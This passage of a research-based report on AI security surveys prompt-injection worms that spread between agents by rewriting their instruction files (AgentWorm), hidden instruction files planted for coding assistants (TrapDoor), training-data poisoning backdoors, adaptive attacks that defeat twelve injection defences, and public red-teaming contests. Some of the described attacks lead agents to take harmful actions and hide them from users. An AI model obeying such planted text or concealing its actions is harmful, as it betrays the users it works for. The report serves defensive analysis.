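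A worm can persist more easily in agents that can edit their own settings. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, the agent that the false Cline release installed. OpenClaw agents can chat with one another in shared channels, and each loads a file of standing instructions whenever it starts. An infected agent's messages lead another agent to add the worm's text to its own file. That agent then carries out the attacker's task every time it starts and passes the text on when it chats with others.

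In 2,250 trials on an isolated test network, 63 percent of attacks completed the whole cycle. The rate ranged from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5. The worm spread best through add-on skills, succeeding 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent through a direct message and 51 percent through a web page. In each of 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts.

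The worm's text became vaguer when agents passed it on in their own words, and those chains reached three agents on average. Chains that used a fixed web page or skill averaged more than four, in tests that stopped at five. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes, a separately written agent, where 57 percent of attacks succeeded. Hermes scans new skills and loads them only when needed, and both features hindered the worm.

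The researchers then projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents that each talk to five others in every round. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each round, between 37 and 58 percent would stay infected. If each agent talked to only one other, the same amount of cleaning would end the outbreak. The projection assumes that the laboratory success rates hold and that cleaned agents are never patched, so they can be reinfected immediately. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real worm would spread more slowly, partly because people in the same channels might notice the odd requests.

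OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm completely by running the agent's tools in a sandbox, where the altered file disappears when the session ends. Warnings in the agent's instructions only cut the worm's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Blocking the agent's commands stopped the attacker's task but not the spread, because the agent could still edit its file and talk to others. Of 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub, none turned the sandbox on. Only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may be less careful than most, but the result suggests that many owners never change the setting.

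*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a later worm that spreads between different agent products through the files they reload, without any human action. It too is a research demonstration.

Criminals have also planted text for models to read. In May 2026 the security firm Socket reported TrapDoor, a campaign of more than 34 malicious packages that stole cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and cloud credentials, according to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026). The packages also left instruction files for coding assistants. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports that these files contained text invisible to humans.

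The criminals' program was already running on the victim's computer when it planted the files, so they did not need manipulation to get in. They used it as an additional foothold. The presence of the files doesn't prove that any assistant obeyed them, but TrapDoor weakens the objection that criminals will ignore AI systems while ordinary theft is easier, because these criminals committed ordinary theft and targeted AI systems at the same time.

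### Backdoors in the model

A backdoor sits in a model's parameters, so deleting a memory or reinstalling an agent does not remove it, and every copy of the model contains it. The difficulty for the attacker is getting enough poisoned material into the training data, but an October 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions suggests that a very small amount can be enough.

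*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed close to 250 across models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would have made large models safer because developers train them on more text.

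At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about a millionth of the largest training set. An attacker who had to control 0.1 percent of that set would need 260,000 such documents. One person could realistically plant 250 pages, provided the developer collects them and does not filter them out. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

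The gibberish this backdoor produced is harmless, easy to measure and probably easy to teach, because the model only has to connect a phrase with noise. To write software with a hidden flaw, a model must still produce working code that fits the request, put the flaw in a suitable place, and behave normally at other times. Teaching it to do that might take many more examples, or a number that does grow with the size of the model. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is an extrapolation to assume that 250 examples would be enough for those.

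*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* partly addresses this doubt by showing backdoors that make a model write a fixed command. But that is simpler than writing a flaw that fits naturally into whatever program the user has asked for.

The backdoor must also survive later training if the attacker is to use it. Developers train a model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and customers may then train it on their own data. This does little directly to remove the model's response to a trigger that never appears in the new examples. Further clean training weakened the gibberish backdoor somewhat, but NIST cites research in which backdoors survived the customer's training. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will last.

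### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known real attempt to influence models through public text may not have worked, or not in the way people feared. The "Pravda" network, about 150 websites run from Moscow, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", argues that the network may be writing for machines, in the hope that chatbots will repeat its claims.

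In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots had repeated false stories from the pro-Russian Pravda network about a third of the time. It tested them on 15 of the network's stories, as Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a very different result. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They think chatbots refer to such sites when reliable information is scarce. If hardly any reliable outlet has written about an obscure false story, a chatbot that searches for it will mostly find pages from the people who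 spread it. In a small informal test described in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

The two studies tested different chatbots with different questions some months apart, so both figures could be correct. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to push, so its test is suitable for finding failures but not for estimating what ordinary users see. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues covered few topics, and a low average can hide a serious problem with one of them.

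Neither result shows that the network changed a model's training. A chatbot connected to a search engine can cite a Pravda page it has just found, and its parameters may contain nothing from the network. Lawfare argues that both happen, with some false stories drifting into search results and others coming from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The difference affects how hard the influence is to remove, because a company can exclude 150 websites from its search results in an afternoon but would have to retrain a model that had absorbed them.

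### Finding and removing a foothold

Companies have decades of experience in cleaning up after malware. Security software recognises known malicious files, logs record new accounts and unusual connections, and in the worst case a technician can wipe the machine. Footholds in AI systems need different methods:

| Foothold | How someone can find it | What removes it | How it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
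| Conventional malware or a rogue account | Security software, logs, lists of accounts | Deleting it or rebuilding the machine, and changing passwords and keys | A missed account or key |
| False memory | The user reads the list of saved memories | Deleting the entry or clearing the memory | Copies in other entries |
| Planted email or invitation | A search of the mailbox, once someone knows what to look for | Deleting every copy | Another message |
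| Altered instruction file | A comparison with a clean copy | Restoring the file | Another infected agent or package |
| False pages on the web | Tests of chatbots' answers | Excluding the sites from search | New sites |
| Backdoor in a model | Tests that happen to include the trigger, or research on the model's internals | Replacing or retraining the model | The same poisoned data in the next model |

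In some ways a false memory is easier to deal with than malware, because it is usually a sentence in plain language and most assistants let users read and delete saved memories. But users must think to look, and a false preference for one supplier can look just like a real one. Security software also has no malicious file to detect. Microsoft gives security teams searches that find suspicious links in email and chat and show who clicked on them, but someone must still check whether those people's assistants saved a false memory.

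The planted text may be easier to catch when the model first reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity as the models read documents. For each model, the best classifier rated a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 93 percent of the time. These classifiers need access to the model's internals, which the developer has but most customers do not.

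Clean-up after a mixed attack takes longer than after either kind alone. After TrapDoor, Gridinsoft's *TrapDoor Hits npm, PyPI and Crates.io With AI Config Poisoning* warned that uninstalling a package was not enough once it had run. Victims also had to change their exposed credentials, look for ordinary malware and inspect their AI tools' instruction files, a step that a clean-up guide from a few years ago would have missed.

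A foothold in an AI system usually gives the attacker less control than malware does. Malware can run at any hour, search the disk and receive new commands. A false memory has an effect only when the user raises the right subject, and the attacker may never learn whether it did. The altered file in AgentWorm is closer to malware, because it takes effect every time the agent starts, and one version fetched new instructions from the attacker's website.

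Even weak footholds change the illustrative calculation of expected harm, which counted the days until the developer closed the hole. Closing the hole prevents new false memories but does not delete those that assistants have already saved, so the harm to each victim can continue until someone finds the false entry. A company that stores its assistants' memories on its own servers could search for a known false entry and delete it for every user, which would be hard to do with malware on customers' machines. Agents such as OpenClaw keep their files on the owner's computer, so their owners would have to find and delete the entry themselves.

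## Go programs that were beaten, repaired and beaten again

Microsoft and Perplexity each repaired their assistants more than once, but the public record does not show how much harder each repair made the next attack. Researchers have measured this for programs that play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

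KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2-1 after being given a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Even with that advantage, Shin was not confident of winning consistently.

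### Training an opponent to exploit KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could beat KataGo without playing Go well. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary began by playing at random, it first faced an early version of KataGo, then later versions and deeper search as it started to win.

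The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

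They repeated the training against the version with the rule and got a much more dangerous adversary. It beat the released version of KataGo in 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. The same adversary lost to amateur players. Wang and colleagues estimated that training it took 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. A later study by some of the same researchers gave a figure of 10 percent, because it used a higher estimate of how much computing KataGo's training had taken.

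### A blind spot for rings

The adversary wins by placing a small group of stones and letting KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. But it estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

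A KataGo developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network gets too little practice with them. There are also a huge number of varieties, which differ in size, the group inside and the stones around them. An adversary will probably settle on one or two that work, leaving many other weaknesses undiscovered.

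Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, while Shin had needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play. Other people used the method against more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

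Finding the weakness had taken thousands of processor-days, but a skilled player could copy the attack from game records. By August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie was telling livestream viewers that people could beat the top programs by deliberately playing foolishly, according to ifeng's *Go champion Ke Jie shares a sure way to beat AI* (2026, in Chinese). Ke did not name a version of any current program, so this is only an anecdote.

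### Repairs by example

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08 percent of its training games to start from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* reports that the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it won 47 percent of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

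In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two new adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which never lost to the original adversary. The first used another ring of stones and won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The second used what the researchers called a "gift". KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason, then needs to capture one back but can't, because a rule forbids repeating earlier board positions. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

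KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the program's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the gift attack's from 91 percent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, which made a larger ring and won 75 percent of games against the May version.

### Nine rounds and a new kind of network

KataGo's developers wanted to fix the blind spot without weakening its normal play, so they used few examples. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence. They trained a copy of KataGo to beat the latest adversary, trained the adversary to beat the repaired copy, and repeated this nine times. The final version could beat every earlier adversary, but the adversary from the ninth round won 59 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits. The repairs also made KataGo a worse player. The unrepaired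 2022 version won 66 percent of its games against the final one when both searched equally.

The defence looks stronger against two other adversaries, which had not taken part in the nine rounds. They won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 to 5 percent at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary did better against deep search, but its training across all the rounds took 7,337 processor-days, more than three times as many as the original attack.

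KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. As their last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary won only 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the new program plays at least as well as top humans.

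The convolutional design was therefore not the cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions those copies would avoid. Tseng and colleagues also describe another group's network, which combines both designs and is the subject of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). It handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but was still vulnerable. KataGo has since released a transformer network, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger, but greater strength in normal play is little evidence that the weakness is gone.

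The table shows how well each new attack performed. A processor-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. The last column excludes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Version attacked | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Added processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unrepaired | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 |
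| December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | About 1,700 |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,237 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 211 |
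| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 409 |

### Stopping one attack or the whole class

The Go experiments are good evidence that developers can stop a given attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 processor-days and the new attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

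That ratio seems to favour defenders, but they could train against each attack only once they had it. A company that searches for attacks itself must pay for the search as well as the repair. Waiting for criminals to reveal their methods avoids the cost of searching, but customers may lose money before the company makes the repair.

During the nine rounds, KataGo usually still lost a few percent of games to the attack it had just trained against, so "stopped" doesn't mean the attack never worked. That loss rate hardly matters in a tournament, but a thief could keep trying until one attempt worked.

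The stronger claim, that developers can stop a whole class of attacks, did not hold for ring attacks. Each one could be countered, but the researchers found another after every repair. The claim did hold for the passing trick, because the hand-written rule blocked the harmful pass itself, however an adversary got KataGo to make it. Such a rule is harder to write for rings, because whether a ring is in danger depends on the stones around it.

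Repairs in KataGo's official versions did not make new ring attacks take too much computation to be worth finding, which would have helped even if that class of attacks survived. The added training for each new attack fell from 2,223 processor-days to 293, which ten processors could do in a month. Attackers saved effort by starting from an earlier adversary, much as a criminal might reword an old message.

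But these attacks did not all work equally well. Wang and colleagues found that after the first repair, each gain in win rate took more computing. The nine rounds increased the computing needed further, at least against deep search. So the repairs helped, but each one increased the computing needed by far less than the tenfold that would soon exhaust an attacker's budget.

More training of the same kind might still work. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more of it, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical. Tseng and colleagues stopped after nine rounds only because their computing budget ran out, and they suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computing, so that a program can train against many more of them, or using training methods that learn more from each example. *GPT-Red* reports some success with a similar contest between language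 models, which made the defending models more resistant in tests not used in their training.

### How much Go can tell us about other systems

The researchers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could play as many games as their computing budget allowed against a version of KataGo that never changed in response. A company that runs an AI service could notice thousands of strange requests and block the account or update the model during the attack. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning, but did not test any. Such defences would be less effective against someone who practises on a public model and then attacks a private one. Pelrine's wins show that an attack can carry over this way, at least between Go programs.

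Nobody was supervising KataGo either. Almost any amateur watching could have seen the danger and chosen a better move, but a supervisor who relied on KataGo's own estimate of its chances would have noticed too late. An adversary in Go also makes half the moves in a long game, so it has many chances to steer its opponent, while someone who plants text in an email may get only one.

In other ways, Go should have been an easy case for the defenders, which is why Tseng and colleagues chose it. An attacker can make only legal moves, while an email sent to trick an AI assistant can contain almost anything. KataGo already played far better than people, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. Playing Go well also doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attack, whereas an assistant that ignored every suspicious email would be less useful.

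KataGo also trained by self-play, so it always faced an opponent that was trying to beat it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's actual training left a weakness, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the three years since the program's release, even though many professionals used KataGo. This suggests that long public use is weak evidence of safety, but also that attackers may need a lot of computing power to find some weaknesses.

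Several of the researchers worked at FAR.AI, which in 2023 made a pessimistic forecast about whether AI systems would ever become robust. But others can check their results, because they published their code and many of the games. KataGo's creator, David Wu, independently confirmed both the passing trick and the ring attack.

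## Language models under repeated attack

The Go researchers could count the processor-days each new attack took, but the evidence on language models is less clear and seems to conflict. In October 2025 researchers defeated all twelve defences they tested, yet less than a year later the attacks in a leading benchmark worked on a new Claude model only about once in 1,400 attempts. Whether these results show that manipulation is becoming too resource-intensive to sustain depends on who was attacking in each test and how many tries they had.

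### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined what happens when the attacker adapts to the defence and keeps trying.

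In each of their automatic attacks, a program repeatedly proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts after reading how the target had responded. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by rewarding it for texts that came closer to success.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attack |
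|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 95% |
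| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task about as well as with no defence |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. With Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, as few as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks succeeded. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on the same benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96 percent of the time.

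Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls both times, since the planted text has probably caused them. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking program had no information about this check, and 95 percent when it had the full description.

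People did even better than the automatic search. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for beating a selection of the defences by hand, and the more than 500 people who took part collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers compared the two methods, the automatic search succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A single criminal would presumably do worse than 500 people.

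The study shows that attackers can break these defences, but it doesn't measure the cost. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They also gave their program each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial product might not reveal. In their view, a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day. That is the right standard for an assistant with access to a company's bank account, but a thief who hopes to make a few hundred dollars could spend more on a day of computing than the theft would bring in. Many of the tests also used AgentDojo, the simulation that proved a poor guide to attacks on live coding projects.

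Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's leaders, described a discouraging precedent in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years about altered images that fool classifiers, but the best defences had hardly improved in the last four. Carlini broke one defence from a leading security conference by changing one character in the code, which cut the classifier's accuracy under attack to about 5 percent. Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images, because it gives the attacker fewer possibilities, but that defences for text would be much harder to check. Testing an image defence took Carlini two days, but Carlini knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model.

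### Two public contests

In March and April 2025 the security firm Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for prizes worth $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, and a typical goal was to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Participants could attack as the user or plant text in material the agent would read. Planted text had a success rate of 27.1 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks made as the user.

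The researchers then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt made a model break its rules in 20 to 60 percent of the settings. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules in nearly all of them. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. These results suggest that one attack can sometimes reach several suppliers' customers at once, whereas Comiter had worried about many organisations relying on one supplier's model.

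*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's next, harder contest, in which 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models through planted text only. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

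Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Practising on a free model may therefore teach an attacker little about beating the best ones, although attacks that beat the best models can often be reused on others.

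Participants kept finding exploits. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. It would have levelled off if new attacks had become harder to find. However, the organisers made this easier by adding scenarios in a second wave and not fixing the models, so participants could reuse a method that worked. One person's template, with small changes, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

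Participants in the contest needed about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. If each attempt took five minutes, which is only a guess, a success would take about an hour against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 hours against Opus 4.5. In the illustrative calculation of expected harm, an attacker earned $5,000 from a hole that stayed open for one day, which would still pay for 17 hours of work.

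Real attackers would usually need longer. The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action to cause. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn, but they did not study attackers who could respond to the agent and try again in the same conversation.

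### Lower rates in 2026

Claude models soon became resistant to the attacks from the 2025 contest. Only 0.1 percent of single attempts worked on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that a new benchmark replaced the one built from that contest because Claude models were close to the best possible score. FAR.AI's researchers had predicted in 2023 that later systems would withstand old attacks but fall to newer ones.

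The replacement draws on the more recent contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on its tests of the model, gives September results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July, were 0.4 and 4.8 percent. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most others.

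Most of the remaining successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the agent operated a computer through its screen, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent. The rate was 0.3 percent in coding and zero when the agent used other tools. Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection, so the finished products may resist attacks better. In nearly a quarter of the runs, a filter meant to stop hackers and weapon-makers passed the task to an older model, but this made no noticeable difference to the success rate.

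This is real progress, but the attacks in the benchmark were not written for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that models do worse when contestants have targeted them, because the attacks suit those models' particular weaknesses, so it reports only models that were not in the contests. This makes the comparison between developers fairer, but it also means that the 0.1 percent figure covers only attackers who reuse methods that worked on other models. The results on transfer show that such methods can do very badly against a strong model. Nasr and colleagues' work suggests that an attacker who spent weeks on Fable 5.1 itself would find more attacks that succeed.

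Some of Anthropic's tests do use attackers who adapt. Gray Swan's automatic attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03 percent of single attempts, or 2.09 percent with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The model did much worse in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that professional testers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. Even so, if the scenarios were a random sample of what users do, an attacker might still succeed in up to about 2.3 percent of situations, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

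OpenAI's results are mixed. It trained GPT-Red, its automatic attacker, partly to strengthen its own models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that by August only about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Planted text succeeded 3.77 percent of the time. But on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0 percent of the time and against GPT-5.5 20.8 percent of the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

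New models are not always harder to manipulate. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar setbacks. In both contests, how capable a model was had little connection to how well it resisted attack. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more, which is evidence against the idea that better models will become safe without special effort.

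The best-defended models have therefore become harder to manipulate, while the rest have improved much less. A spy who wants one company's files has to get past whatever model that company uses, but a thief who only wants money can look for victims whose assistants run on weaker models. In September 2026, most of the non-Anthropic models that Gray Swan tested still failed about a quarter of the time or more within 15 attempts.

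### Why one model can have several success rates

Published rates for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more, even when everyone has measured correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example. The last two rows of the table come from a benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Which attacks count | Success rate |
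|---|---|---|
| The 2026 contest | Everything that participants tried | 0.5% |
| Rerun of successes from the contest | 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | "Very strong" attacks | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 100 attempts | "Very strong" attacks | 63% |

The contest's figure, unlike the benchmark's, includes beginners' clumsy first attempts. Neither figure measures the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack, which also depends on how many people are trying and whether their text reaches the agent.

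Success rates also depend on whether they are calculated per attempt or per session. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. Zou and colleagues give an average rate of 12.7 percent, apparently because they count sessions, each of which can include many attempts. The 2026 contest's 3.2 percent is a share of attempts, so comparing it with the 12.7 percent would suggest a large improvement that the figures don't support.

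A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time in July and 4.8 percent in September. The model was the same, but Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and ran the September test with Anthropic's misuse filters on.

An agent's vulnerability can depend more on its task than on its model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate by the 200th attempt reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that fills in web forms.

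OpenAI's 3.77 percent for Sol and Gray Swan's 20.0 percent come from different attacks, different tasks and different numbers of attempts, so neither is evidence against the other. The safest comparisons are between models in the same version of the same test. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

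### A hundred attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so that one result says nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 percent, the figure mentioned earlier.

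| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If a developer cuts the success rate of attacks from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle for someone who has to write each message by hand, but it hardly matters to someone whose program sends each one for a fraction of a cent.

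But real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually exaggerates how often simple repetition succeeds. Some targets are easy and some are nearly impossible, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. In the 2026 contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 but never beat it in 24 of 37 scenarios. If half of all targets can never be beaten and attempts on the other half succeed 2 percent of the time, the average success rate is still 1 percent per attempt. But after 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has beaten only 43 percent of them, compared with the 63 percent the formula predicts.

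The published success rates also rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. Attackers had a 4.7 percent chance of beating Opus 4.5 on each attempt, so the formula predicts a 38 percent chance of success within ten attempts and 99 percent within 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, independent attempts would have reached 79 percent by the eighth try, but the real attacks needed about 200 tries.

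Attackers can learn from earlier attempts. When Nasr and colleagues used a program to attack Data Sentinel, the program's first attempts failed almost completely, but it later found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. Several models in the 2026 contest began to fail more often after participants had made between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good method and reused it. An estimate of an attacker's success rate based on the first hundred attempts could therefore be far too low for the next thousand.

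### Filters, bans and new accounts

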